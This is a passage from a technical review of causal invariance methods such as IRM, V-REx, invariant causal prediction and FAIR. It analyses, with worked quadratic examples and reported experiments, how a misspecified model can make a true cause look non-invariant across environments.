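The proof depends on $m\in\mathcal H$. The function $m$ has both the lowest risk and a zero gradient in every environment, so IRM's constraint can remove competitors of $m$ but never $m$ itself. Remove $m$ from the class and this argument is lost. The quadratic example satisfies the assumptions about invariance and overlap, yet ordinary training gives a usable line and a tight IRM constraint gives almost nothing. (The normal inputs make the loss unbounded, but cutting off their extreme tails would barely change the numbers.)

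The experiments of Ahuja and colleagues don't test the misspecified case either. In one, the true function and the model were both linear in ten inputs. The squared error of the estimated coefficients was lower for IRM than for ordinary training with 50 observations (0.57 against 0.65), but higher with 2,000 (0.035 against 0.018).

In another experiment, they coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to classify whether each digit was below five. They kept each image with a probability that depended on whether its colour matched its class. The probabilities were 0.9 for a match and 0.1 otherwise in one training environment, 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. Since the digit determines the label, this selection changes how often each kind of image occurs but not its correct label. With 60,000 samples, the test error was 8.2% for ordinary training and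 9.6% for IRM. The network reads digits well, so it isn't misspecified in the way a straight line fitted to a curve is.

*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* does analyse covariate shift under misspecification, and combines invariance constraints with environments that it simulates by random reweighting.

### V-REx and IRM on images with shifted inputs

Krueger and colleagues tested their own claim on Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues designed. A network has to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, and colour is the spurious feature. Green digits belong to the higher class 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. To this change in the colour's meaning they added a shift in the inputs, in three versions:

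- They varied the proportion of digits from the lower class, which also changes how common each label is.
- They removed 0 and 5 and varied the proportion of images showing 1, 2, 6 or 7, which shifts the causal feature.
- They used two shades of each colour and varied how often each shade appeared, which shifts the spurious feature.

V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three versions. The comparison was repeated with 340 random combinations of training settings at each level of shift, to check that poor settings weren't to blame. Under strong shifts, IRM never beat chance, but V-REx did in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions. Under milder shifts, V-REx succeeded less often than IRM because it more often learned degenerate rules, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests.

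These results show that IRMv1 can fail when a shift in the inputs accompanies a change in a spurious feature. They are weaker evidence that V-REx solves the problem, since most settings failed for it too. They also don't isolate misspecification, because the strongest shifts leave the environments with almost no images of the same kind, which makes comparison difficult, and the network is flexible enough to fit its training sets almost perfectly. On the DomainBed benchmark suite, with settings chosen using only the training environments, V-REx, IRM and ordinary training all scored about 52% on Colored MNIST.

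### A restricted final predictor is a different problem

In IRM, the class of functions can be too small for the features $\Phi$ or for the final predictor $w$ that acts on them. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) remark in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that the set of invariant predictors depends on both classes. The straight-line example restricts the predictor as a whole. Kamath and colleagues study the case where $\Phi$ may be any function but $w$ may only multiply its output by a number, as in IRMv1.

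Under that restriction, every predictor that is invariant in the full sense provably passes the scalar check, but some predictors that pass the check are not invariant in the full sense. In one counterexample, $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time in every environment, while $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Full IRM ignores $X_2$ and predicts $0.8X_1$. The scalar version predicts 0.956 when both inputs are $+1$ and 0.294 when $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$. Flipping the signs of both inputs flips the sign of its prediction.

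One can see where the extra solution comes from by writing $s$ and $t$ for those two predictions and $\beta$ for the probability that $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$. The gradient is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)s^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)t^2=(0.9-\beta)s+(\beta-0.1)t.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(s,t)$ that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it for every $\beta$. Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves either $s=t$, which gives the invariant predictor or zero, or $s+t=1.25$, which gives two predictors that use $X_2$. Adding more environments of this kind can't remove these two predictors. In a test where $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ only 10% of the time, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for scalar IRM. As $\lambda$ increases, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ordinary training solution to the scalar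 IRM solution and relies more on the spurious input.

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a Colored MNIST version of this case. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ordinary training, but the two did about equally badly. On the original task, IRMv1 had done clearly better than ordinary training.

This problem differs from misspecification of the predictor class. In the counterexample, $\Phi$ can represent every function of the two inputs, including the correct one, but the scalar check accepts too many predictors. If $\Phi$ is restricted to straight lines in $X_1$, it can't represent the correct function, and the check rejects every useful approximation to it. The theorem that full invariance implies scalar invariance also fails under this restriction, because it relies on $\Phi$ outputting the whole prediction, which is impossible if $\Phi$ must be a line and the prediction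 is a curve.

Both problems can occur in one dataset. Suppose, as before, that B adds 1 to $X_2$, so that the relation between $Y$ and the two inputs really changes. A linear predictor in $X_1$ and $X_2$ has three coefficients, and two environments impose only two scalar conditions. Approximately

$$-0.34+0.93X_1+0.5X_2$$

satisfies both, with an average risk of 0.31. Full IRM would reject the pair of inputs, because the conditional mean of $Y$ given both differs by 0.5 between A and B. A hard scalar constraint accepts this predictor, and if $X_1$ alone is the alternative, misspecification leaves it with almost no competition. Adding $X_1^2$ to the class would bring back the true curve, but its risk is 0.5, so scalar IRM would still prefer a predictor that uses the effect.

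## Can one tell a wrong model from a changed mechanism?

Suppose an analyst finds a slope of 1 in environment A and a slope of 3 in environment B. Either one curve, $Y=X_1+0.5\,X_1^2+N$, holds in both environments and the straight line is the wrong model, or the line is right and the mechanism of $Y$ has changed from $0.25+X_1$ in A to $-1.75+3X_1$ in B. Under both explanations, a straight-line fit to each environment gives the same coefficients and the same risk of 0.625. To tell them apart, the analyst must examine how $Y$ depends on $X_1$ within smaller ranges of $X_1$.

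### What each explanation predicts

The curve's slope at any input $x$ is $1+x$ in both environments. The slope should therefore vary with $x$ within each environment and be the same in A and B wherever their inputs overlap. If the mechanism instead changed from one line to another, the slope is constant within each environment and differs between A and B even at the same inputs.

| Quantity | One curve in A and B | A different line in each |
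|---|---|---|
| Slope in A, for $X_1$ below 0 and above 0 | 0.22 and 1.78 | 1 and 1 |
| Slope in B, for $X_1$ below 2 and above 2 | 2.22 and 3.78 | 3 and 3 |
| Slope for $X_1$ between 0.5 and 1.5, in A and in B | 1.93 and 2.07 | 1 and 3 |
| Mean of $Y$ at $X_1=1.5$, in A and in B | 2.63 and 2.63 | 1.75 and 2.75 |

Even when A and B follow the same curve, their slopes between 0.5 and 1.5 differ slightly, because A's observations cluster towards the lower end of that interval and B's towards the upper end. The remaining difference is 0.14, down from 2.

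The within-environment comparison applies Buja and colleagues' definition of a well-specified slope, treating the lower and upper halves of A as two input distributions. The analyst must split A by $X_1$ alone, because selecting observations by $Y$ would change the relation.

### A procedure and the data it needs

For one input, the check could go like this:

1. Choose the cut points before looking at $Y$.
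2. Fit a separate line in each part of each environment, and compare the slopes within the environment. A clear difference means that the straight line is wrong.
3. Find the interval of inputs that both environments cover well, and compare the slope and the level of $Y$ there. A clear difference means that the relation between $Y$ and this input has changed.
4. If the lines differ overall but the environments agree in the shared interval, attribute the overall difference to the model, as far as that interval can show.

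Steps 2 and 3 test different things, and a mechanism can be both curved and changed. Drift within A shows that the line is wrong, but not that B follows the same curve.

Step 3 needs far more data than comparing the slopes of A's two halves. With 100 observations per environment, those slopes differ by more than four standard errors if the curve is real. But only about 22% of each environment's observations lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and they cover a short range, so even a real change from slope 1 to slope 3 would amount to only about two standard errors there. With 1,000 observations per environment, it would be about seven. The Chow test almost always rejects $\{X_1\}$ at 100 observations, so at some sample sizes an analyst can tell that the lines differ but not why.

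Instead of using the interval, the analyst can weight both environments so that $X_1$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in each. The best slope is then 2 in both environments if they share a single curve, but still 1 and 3 if the mechanism changed. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 observations are only as informative as about 135 equally weighted ones. Weighting A to match B's distribution would reduce that number to less than one.

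Comparing the environments at a single input is also risky. The lines $0.25+x$ and $-1.75+3x$ cross at $x=1$, halfway between the two means, where the overlap is best. An analyst who compared only the average of $Y$ at $X_1=1$ would find 1.25 in both environments and conclude that nothing had changed.

Buja and colleagues propose another check within a single environment. It compares a slope's variance under the textbook formula with a variance that remains correct under misspecification. In A the second is 1.8 times the first. The test works separately for each coefficient, but uneven noise also moves the ratio away from 1, and some forms of misspecification leave it at 1. They are cautious about diagnostics in general, because adding terms until the residuals look right makes the usual tests invalid on the same data, and because with many inputs the residuals tend to look as the model assumes,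 whatever the true noise is. They take the second result from the statistician Enno Mammen.

An unrecorded cause of $Y$ that is more common in B would also produce disagreement at equal inputs, even if $Y$'s mechanism were unchanged. Step 3 therefore establishes only that the relation between $Y$ and the *recorded* inputs has changed.

Even so, that is the right comparison for choosing between sets of inputs. In the version of the example where B adds 1 to the effect $X_2$, the average of $Y$ is the same in A and B at equal values of $X_1$, but 0.5 lower in B at equal values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The comparison therefore favours the cause $X_1$ alone, whereas the excess risk of a common linear predictor favoured the pair.

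### When the inputs do not overlap

Suppose A's inputs all lie in one region and B's in another, with no value in common. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the conditional means of $Y$ in the two environments. Then define

$$\mu(x)=\begin{cases}\mu_A(x) & \text{where A has data,}\\ \mu_B(x) & \text{where B has data.}\end{cases}$$

This single function fits both environments perfectly, whatever $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are. One can join the whole conditional distributions of $Y$ the same way. So some stable mechanism always fits the data just as well as a changed one, and more observations from the same two environments can't distinguish them.

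Normal distributions overlap everywhere in theory, but samples from them may not overlap at all. If the variance of $X_1$ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the midpoint between A and B is 4.5 standard deviations from each mean, and about four observations in a million fall beyond it. The within-environment check also becomes weaker. The two halves of A now have slopes of 0.75 and 1.25, which differ by about 1.5 standard errors with 1,000 observations. The overall slopes in A and B are still 1 and 3, and that difference is easy to detect.

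Telling a wrong model from a changed mechanism here requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. If the steepness is 1 near $x=0$ and 3 near $x=2$, a single smooth curve must become steeper by at least 1 per unit somewhere in between. Someone who knows that the true relation bends less than this can conclude that the mechanism changed. One could also fit a quadratic to A's data alone and extend it to B. With the original variance and 1,000 observations, the quadratic would predict B's slope of 3 to within about 0.15, and a changed mechanism would be unlikely to match that prediction. But the match would persuade only someone who already thinks a quadratic is a reasonable shape outside the range of A.

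The general null hypothesis of invariant causal prediction requires equal conditional distributions only at values that occur in both environments. If no values occur in both, it is trivially true. Suppose that B adds a constant to $X_2$ so large that its values no longer overlap with those in A. Then $\{X_2\}$ passes, although its relation to $Y$ has changed. $\{X_1\}$ also passes, and there the data do allow a comparison. Because the two sets have no variable in common, the method reports no causes. Results should distinguish sets that were tested and not rejected from sets that could not be tested.

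With several inputs, the environments must overlap in all of them jointly. If ten independent inputs each shifted as $X_1$ does between A and B, only about three in ten million of A's observations would lie in the shared interval for all ten. The environments overlap more when the model has fewer inputs, which is a reason to run the comparison on small candidate sets first.

### Differences between published studies

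People who combine published studies face this problem without the individual records. Suppose three large studies of the quadratic relation, with $X_1$ centred on 0, 1 and 2, report slopes of 1, 2 and 3. A standard random-effects analysis, which treats each study's true effect as a draw from a distribution, would estimate that the effect varies between populations with a standard deviation of about 1. A reader would probably take this as real variation in how $Y$ responds to $X_1$. Plotted against each study's average input $m$, the slopes fall on the line $1+m$. This pattern suggests a wrong model but doesn't prove it, because a mechanism that really changed could also vary with the average input.

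Summary statistics can hide a difference in the inputs' joint distribution. In the earlier example of a small step at $X_1=X_2$, both inputs are standard normal whether their correlation is 0 or 0.99. Two studies could therefore report identical means and standard deviations for every input, while the step moves each slope by 0.06 in one study and 0.56 in the other. A published correlation matrix would reveal the difference in this example, but not in every case, because the best linear fit can depend on the full shape of the joint distribution.

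Conventional standard errors can make the problem worse by exaggerating how surprising a difference is. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six neighbourhood characteristics. For the percentage of industrial use, the conventional standard error was 0.32 and the robust one 0.59, so using the robust error lowered the coefficient's $t$-value from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the conventional error was too large instead. Robust (sandwich) errors are therefore the better choice for comparing such coefficients between cities, although they can't remove a real difference between two best-fitting lines.

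### Tolerating small violations

One can relax exact invariance and accept any set of inputs whose common predictor is nearly optimal in every environment, for example with an average excess risk below a threshold $\tau$. This separates causes from spurious features only if misspecification shifts the fit on the cause less than the real change in mechanism shifts the fit on the spurious feature.

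The running example shows when that is true. Let $Y=X_1+c\,X_1^2+N$, let $X_2$ be a noisy copy of $Y$ with noise variance 0.5, and let B add 1 to $X_2$. The table gives the average excess risk of the best common linear predictor.

| Curvature $c$ | $X_1$ alone | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Does a threshold separate them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.021 | Yes, for example $\tau=0.01$ |
| 0.12 | 0.029 | 0.027 | No |
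| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.106 | No |

At $c=0.5$, any threshold that admits the true cause also admits the pair, and a threshold between 0.106 and 0.5 admits only the pair. The order reverses at a curvature of about 0.12, but this value depends on the size of both shifts, so no value of $\tau$ is safe in general. To choose $\tau$, an analyst would need an outside estimate of how far the true relation departs from a line, and with that estimate it would usually be simpler to put the curve into the model.

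If the aim is prediction in one known target environment, labelled data from that environment can replace the threshold. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They train one predictor per candidate set of inputs on plentiful source data, then use a few labelled target observations to choose among the predictors or combine them. They also compare these predictors with a linear model fitted to the target data alone, to guard against transfer that makes predictions worse.

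Their answer depends on the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in target risk between the best candidate and the next. When the best candidate is close to optimal in the target, about $1/\Delta$ labelled observations are enough to benefit from it, beyond a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. They also prove that no method can reliably succeed with far fewer. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 therefore requires about 100 observations, whereas picking the candidate with the lowest target error could require 10,000. If the margin is too small to detect, the wrong choice increases target risk only slightly.

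The paper's "realizability assumption" is that the conditional mean is linear, so a linear model is correctly specified. Under this assumption, an invariant set has the same best linear predictor in source and target. The main guarantee doesn't use the assumption. It covers any collection of candidate sets, invariant or not, because it involves only their risk in the target.

So the guarantee still holds when the model is misspecified, but it doesn't make target data favour the predictor that uses the cause. If a target centres $X_1$ on 4 and leaves the mechanism of $X_2$ in the original example unchanged, the pooled line in $X_1$ has a risk of 21.1 there, while $X_1+0.5X_2$ has a risk of 0.25. Even if the target also adds 3 to $X_2$, the second risk is only 2.5. Target data would rightly favour the predictor that uses the effect, and with enough of them a line fitted in the target would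 have a lower risk than either, but these comparisons don't show which input causes $Y$.

### Letting the mechanism of Y change

Another way out is to stop requiring a stable mechanism for $Y$ at all. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, do this for outcomes with a fixed number of categories. They write the probability of each category $y$ as

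$$P(Y^e=y\mid X^e_S=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big),$$

where $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment and $\psi^e$ may change, but can be estimated from the inputs alone.

The stable part comes from effects of $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is either yes or no, and $X_2$ is one of its effects. At some value of $X_1$, $X_2$ averages 5 when $Y$ is yes and 1 when $Y$ is no, in every environment. If $X_2$ averages 3.4 at that value of $X_1$ in unlabelled records from a new environment, then $1+4p=3.4$, where $p$ is the share of those records with $Y$ equal to yes, so $p$ is 60%. The calculation works no matter how much the mechanism of $Y$ has changed.

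The same question then applies to a different variable, because the method needs effects whose own mechanisms are exactly stable (one fewer than the number of categories, in its basic form) and has to model how they depend on $X_1$ and $Y$. If a linear model misses a curve in that relation and puts the average for "yes" at 4 instead of 5, the estimate rises from 60% to 80%. A stable effect can also look unstable when $X_1$ shifts, for the same reason that a stable $Y$ did.

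To choose the effects, Goddard and Xiang add a penalty that compares the mean residuals of a pooled fit across the training environments. They acknowledge that this is a weaker check than testing for full invariance. If the model is misspecified, the result can also depend on the relative sizes of the environments, as it did for the default residual test in invariant causal prediction.

They also assume that the inputs cover the same range in every environment, which sets the overlap problem aside. In their simulations, the means of the causes shifted a lot, from between 1 and 2 in training to between $-2$ and $-1$ in the test. With a yes-or-no outcome and one effect, their method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. But each effect was a linear function of the causes once $Y$ was known, so even the linear version of the method had the right model.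 These results support the method when $Y$'s mechanism changes, but they don't show how it behaves when the model is misspecified.

Their error bound includes a term for how far the effects' mechanisms differ between training and test. That term involves the test labels, which the analyst doesn't have, so the analyst can't use it as a tolerance threshold. They leave an extension to approximate invariance for future work.

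### A score that assumes the causes do not shift

In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) propose a diagnostic for trained models. For each feature and environment, they replace the feature's values with random draws from a reference environment and record how much the model's predictions change on average. The *normalised sensitivity ratio* is the variance of these average changes across environments divided by their squared mean. The diagnostic classifies a feature as causal if its ratio is zero and as spurious if it is positive.

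For a linear model, the movement for feature $j$ is

$$|\hat w_j|\;\mathbb E\big|X_j^{\text{ref}}-X_j^{e}\big|,$$

and the weight $\hat w_j$ cancels in the ratio. What remains depends only on how the feature itself is distributed in each environment. The outcome $Y$ doesn't enter at all. The score therefore detects whether a feature shifts, and it identifies causes only under the added assumption that spurious features shift and causal ones don't.

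That assumption rules out the situation in which a wrong model makes a cause look unstable. If the causes have the same distribution everywhere, the best line in the causes is also the same everywhere, however curved the truth is. In the quadratic example with a third environment centred on 1, and A as the reference, $X_1$ gets a score of about 0.07 although it is the only cause. (With A and B alone every feature would score zero, because the method needs at least three environments.)

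Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the score may misclassify causal features when those features shift, as when hospitals serve different populations. They intend it for differences such as equipment calibration. Among other checks, they recommend confirming that the presumed causes have stable averages. This helps someone who already has good candidates for the causes, but not someone who wants to use the score to find them.

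Their data show that the condition is hard to meet. On synthetic data that satisfy it, the score ranked every spurious feature above every causal one, for an AUROC of 1.000 (guessing would give 0.5). For real data, they used bicycle rentals, split into environments by time of year, and counted temperature among the causes. Average temperature differed between the environments by 6.2 to 9.4 °C. On these data, the best version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.69, and the linear version reached 0.48.

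## Does a more flexible model solve the problem?

With unlimited data, a predictor class that contains the true conditional mean removes the apparent non-invariance. In the quadratic example, adding $X_1^2$ is enough. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the curve needs a more general method, such as splines, random forests or neural networks, and has to estimate the shape from a finite sample. The estimate is usually smoother than the true curve, which brings back a weaker form of the same drift.

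### Smoothing errors depend on where the inputs lie

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of $Y$ at $X_1=1$ by averaging over nearby observations, with weights that fall off like a normal curve with standard deviation 0.2. The true mean is 1.5 in both A and B, but even with unlimited data, the estimate is 1.37 in A and 1.67 in B. A has more observations just below 1 than just above it, and B has the reverse, so each average is pulled towards the centre of its own environment. If $X_1$ had the same distribution in A and B, the errors would be equal and cancel when the estimates were compared.

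Narrowing the window to a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the gap from 0.30 to 0.08, but fewer observations then contribute to each estimate. The window that predicts best shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The smoothing error and the standard error at a single point then both shrink like $n^{-2/5}$. A test that averages the discrepancy over many points has a standard error of order $n^{-1/2}$, which shrinks faster, so the smoothing error can grow relative to it. More data can then make a false rejection more likely, as it did with the straight line. The analyst can counter this by smoothing less than is best for prediction, but the fit will be noisier.

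### Nonlinear invariant causal prediction

To use flexible models, ICP needs a test of whether $Y$ is independent of the environment given a set of inputs. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six kinds of test. One checks whether knowing the environment improves a prediction of $Y$ from the inputs. Another checks whether knowing $Y$ improves a prediction of the environment from the inputs. A third estimates several quantiles of $Y$ from the pooled data and checks whether observations exceed them equally often in every environment. They found a flexible version of linear ICP's default test most dependable. It replaces the pooled line with a more general pooled fit, such as a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves, one per input), and again compares the residuals between environments.

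In the quadratic example, the pooled fit approaches the true curve and the residuals approach the noise $N$ in both environments, so the true cause passes the test. But the test assumes that the noise is equally large at every input. If $Y$ were noisier at high values of $X_1$, the residuals would spread more widely in B, and the test would reject the true cause even with a perfect fit.

Like the default linear test, the more flexible test can miss a real change when the model's errors in two environments are opposite. Suppose $Y$ is $2X+N$ in one environment and $-X+N$ in the other, and $X$ has the same symmetric distribution around zero in both. With equal sample sizes, the residuals from the pooled fit are $1.5X+N$ and $-1.5X+N$, which have the same distribution, so the test wrongly accepts the relation as stable. Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest also checking whether the residuals correlate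 with the input in each environment.

The simulations used one causal graph with six variables. Each variable served in turn as the target, and the nonlinear functions, interventions and noise varied. In every family of tests, ICP reported a false cause in slightly under 5% of cases on average, as intended. Its power was low. The score for power was the size of the overlap between the reported and true sets of causes divided by the size of their union, or 1 if both sets were empty. Most methods averaged about 0.4, while a method that always reported no causes would average 0.33, because two of the six targets have none. The score reached about a third for the target with one cause and about a tenth for the target with three.

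Linear ICP also kept its false reports below 5% in these simulations, mostly by returning the empty set. ICP can avoid false reports even when its test rejects the true set, so the low rate of false reports doesn't show that the flexible tests accepted the true set as often as they should. Heinze-Deml and colleagues saw signs of such rejections. For the target with one cause, power fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000, which they attribute to estimation bias that becomes significant in larger samples.

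They suggest using linear ICP where there are strong reasons to believe in linearity, because it should have more power. Otherwise, one might start with linear ICP and switch to a nonlinear version if, for example, every linear model fails. That condition would not be met in their two examples where linear ICP selects an ancestor or an effect of $Y$, because one linear model passes in each.

### Fertility predictions for a continent left out

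The fertility study gives some evidence from real data. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and ran nonlinear ICP with the quantile test on the other five. They then predicted how much each left-out country's log fertility rate had changed between 1973 and 2008. Their interval for a country combines the intervals of all accepted models. The table shows how often the intervals contained the actual change.

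| Intended coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest on all inputs | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change on the other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The random forest is very flexible, but on a new continent its intervals contain the true value much less often than intended. The intervals from nonlinear ICP contain it slightly more often than intended. This supports nonlinear ICP as a cautious way to predict for a new population. It is weaker evidence that the method identifies causes, because combining many models widens the intervals, and a simple average of the other continents also achieved the intended coverage at the 95% level.

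### No test works without assumptions about shape

In 2018 the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a limit on tests of whether two variables are independent given a continuous third variable. If such a test rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the two are conditionally independent, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, at any sample size. It is therefore no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

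When the environments' inputs don't overlap, a single stitched-together function fits both. A similar problem arises with a continuous input even when the environments overlap, because no value of $X_1$ occurs twice in the sample. A function that jumped back and forth fast enough could pass through one line at all of A's inputs and a different line at all of B's. A test has no power unless it rules out such functions, usually by assuming that the true curve is smooth. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that all six of their tests assume the dependence on the inputs is "simple" in some sense. A flexible model therefore replaces the assumption of a straight line with a milder one about how quickly the curve can bend.

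### Flexible tests that reject a linear cause

Patel used simulations to measure how badly flexible tests can go wrong. Each had ten inputs, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. He tested the true set of causes 150 times per design, so every rejection in these trials was a mistake. The mechanism generating $Y$ was linear, nonlinear but always rising ("monotone"), or nonlinear and leveling off ("saturating"). The last column gives the share of trials in which the test correctly rejected a set containing the true causes plus an effect of $Y$.

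| Test design | Linear | Monotone | Saturating | Rejects an added effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by fitted value | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Richer fit, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Richer fit, group by inputs | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

The intended false-rejection rate was 0.05. The first two designs are natural choices, but they failed even when the mechanism was linear, a case where a straight-line test would have used the right model.

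The first design fits a pooled kernel regression, a flexible smoother. It then groups observations with similar fitted values and compares residuals between environments within each group. But observations with similar fitted values can have very different inputs, so the inputs within a group still differ between environments, and so does the smoothing error.

Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure in the same work as their impossibility theorem. It fits two regressions, one predicting $Y$ (or functions of it) from the inputs and the other predicting the environment, and tests whether their residuals are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two regression errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Patel found that the regression predicting the environment breaks down under strong interventions, which separate the environments so well that the inputs almost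 determine which environment an observation comes from.

He blames the lack of overlap more than regularisation, because cutting the regression penalty from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ lowered the false-rejection rate from 1.000 "only" to 0.133. A drop that large suggests that regularisation caused most of the false rejections, although poor overlap may well explain why the test needs such an accurate regression and why some excess false rejections remain.

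To repair the test, he first fits a richer model, with a linear term and smooth components at several scales, so that its bias varies less between environments. He then groups observations by the inputs themselves and shuffles the environment labels within each group to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The resulting rates of 0.060 to 0.087 are close to the target. However, the repaired test has less power, and an added effect of $Y$ passes it in 72% of trials. This is acceptable for ICP as long as the true causes pass too.

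In a second experiment, with 1,000 inputs and four true causes, the extra flexibility hurt performance in small samples. The mechanism was a straight line with a ripple of height 0.5. On the same overlap score, linear ICP reached 0.31 with 250 observations and 0.50 with 2,000, while the kernel version of ICP scored 0.00 and 0.41. Neither reported a false cause at 2,000 observations. Linear ICP did at least as well at every sample size, even though its model was wrong. However, there were only eight repetitions, and a ripple favors a linear model because it averages out over a wide range.

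### A separate line in each environment

Mey and Castro's local linear models, which fit a separate line in each environment, are a compromise. The test compares the smallest and largest residual sums of squares, using simulation to find how far apart they would be by chance. In the example where $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, the test correctly selects $X_1$. The sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ pass, while the empty set and $\{X_2\}$ fail, so $X_1$ is the only variable in both passing sets.

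But if $X_1$ varied more in B than in A, the test would reject the cause because the lines don't capture the curvature. Only $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would then pass, and the method would report $X_2$.

The method is less likely to reject the correct set, $\{X_1\}$, when each environment covers a short range of inputs. With variances of 0.05 in A and 0.1 in B, the residual variances for $\{X_1\}$ are 0.501 and 0.505, and the gap reaches two standard errors only at about 290,000 observations per environment. But a narrower range also makes wrong sets harder to reject. The residual variances for $\{X_2\}$ are now 0.300 and 0.289, and detecting that difference takes about 11,000 observations per environment. With fewer, both single-variable sets usually pass and the method reports no causes.

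Mey and Castro found the same trade-off in a simulated nonlinear system, a five-variable version of the Lorenz equations plus an unrelated random walk. They cut the time series into windows and treated each as an environment. With very short windows almost every set of inputs passed, and with long ones none did, because the linear approximation broke down. They chose 25 observations per window, which was in the range where the method tended to report something. The method found all but one of the true connections and added three false ones, which they attribute to misspecification.

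When the mechanism is linear but its slopes change between environments, the method works as intended. In 300 simulated datasets of this kind, it missed at least one true cause in 3% of them, while ordinary linear ICP did so in 97%. When the slopes were constant and only one environment in 100 differed from the rest, the method missed a cause more often than linear ICP (70% against 50%).

### One class to predict and another to test

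Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, separate two jobs that a single predictor class usually does. A function $g$ from a class $\mathcal G$ predicts $Y$. For each environment, a second function $f_e$ from a class $\mathcal F$ looks for a pattern in the errors. With squared error, their estimator, called FAIR, solves

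$$\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{f_e\in\mathcal F_{S_g}}\ \sum_e \mathbb E_e\Big[\tfrac12(Y-g)^2+\gamma\big\{(Y-g)f_e-\tfrac12 f_e^2\big\}\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the penalty weight and $S_g$ is the set of inputs that $g$ uses. The testing functions may use only those inputs. To see what the penalty measures, let $\delta_e$ be the conditional mean of $Y$ given these inputs in environment $e$, minus $g$. Completing the square gives

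$$\mathbb E_e\big[(Y-g)f_e-\tfrac12f_e^2\big]=\tfrac12\mathbb E_e[\delta_e^2]-\tfrac12\mathbb E_e[(f_e-\delta_e)^2].$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains $\delta_e$, the maximum is half the mean square of $\delta_e$, which is zero only if $g$ is the conditional mean in that environment. With a smaller $\mathcal F$, the maximum measures only part of the error. If both classes consist of straight lines, the penalty is half the excess risk of a common predictor.

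That connection shows how FAIR behaves in the version of the example where B adds 1 to $X_2$. For each set of inputs, the table gives twice the lowest value of the objective, averaged over A and B.

| Functions allowed in both classes | $X_1$ alone | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | $1.125+0.5\gamma$ | $0.27+0.02\gamma$ |
| Any function | $0.5$ | $0.262+0.0123\gamma$ |

A more flexible model corrects FAIR's ranking in this case. With linear functions, FAIR selects the pair at every penalty weight $\gamma$. With unrestricted functions, it selects the cause alone once $\gamma$ exceeds about 19. Gu and colleagues recommend a larger value, such as 36, for causal discovery.

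A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem in the original example, where the mechanism of $X_2$ is the same in A and B. FAIR looks for the most predictive invariant set instead of intersecting all of them, so even with unlimited flexibility it would choose $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Gu and colleagues prove that, in general, FAIR returns the parents of $Y$, any direct effects of $Y$ that the interventions don't affect, and the other parents of those effects. They call this set the "pragmatic direct causes" because nothing in the data contradicts it and its relation to $Y$ stays stable as long as future interventions affect only the same variables as past ones.

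The main theorem for FAIR with neural networks assumes that, for any set of inputs that would bias the prediction, the mean outcome given those inputs differs between environments. If the penalty weight $\gamma$ is large enough, the estimation error is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the network's error in approximating the true function, a complexity term that shrinks as the sample grows, and a remainder. The remainder is $\gamma$ times a similar error for all sets of inputs, and it vanishes once that error is small compared with the drift FAIR has to detect. Until then, a network or sample that is too small acts like misspecification, and increasing $\gamma$ loosens the bound.

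The theorem describes the exact solution of the optimisation problem. Gu and colleagues approximate that solution by gradient training, which they found unstable, then refit an ordinary regression on the selected inputs to improve the result.

In their best test on real data, they tried to recover the five causes of an infrared sensor reading in a laboratory light tunnel: three light intensities and the angles of two polarising filters. With 1,000 observations from each of two environments, the neural-network version recovered all five. The linear version missed the two angles, whose effect follows a squared cosine, and nonlinear ICP selected no variables. However, the two environments differed in interventions on other sensors, not on the five causes, so the experiment shows that a flexible model class can find a curved effect but doesn't test what happens when the causes themselves shift.

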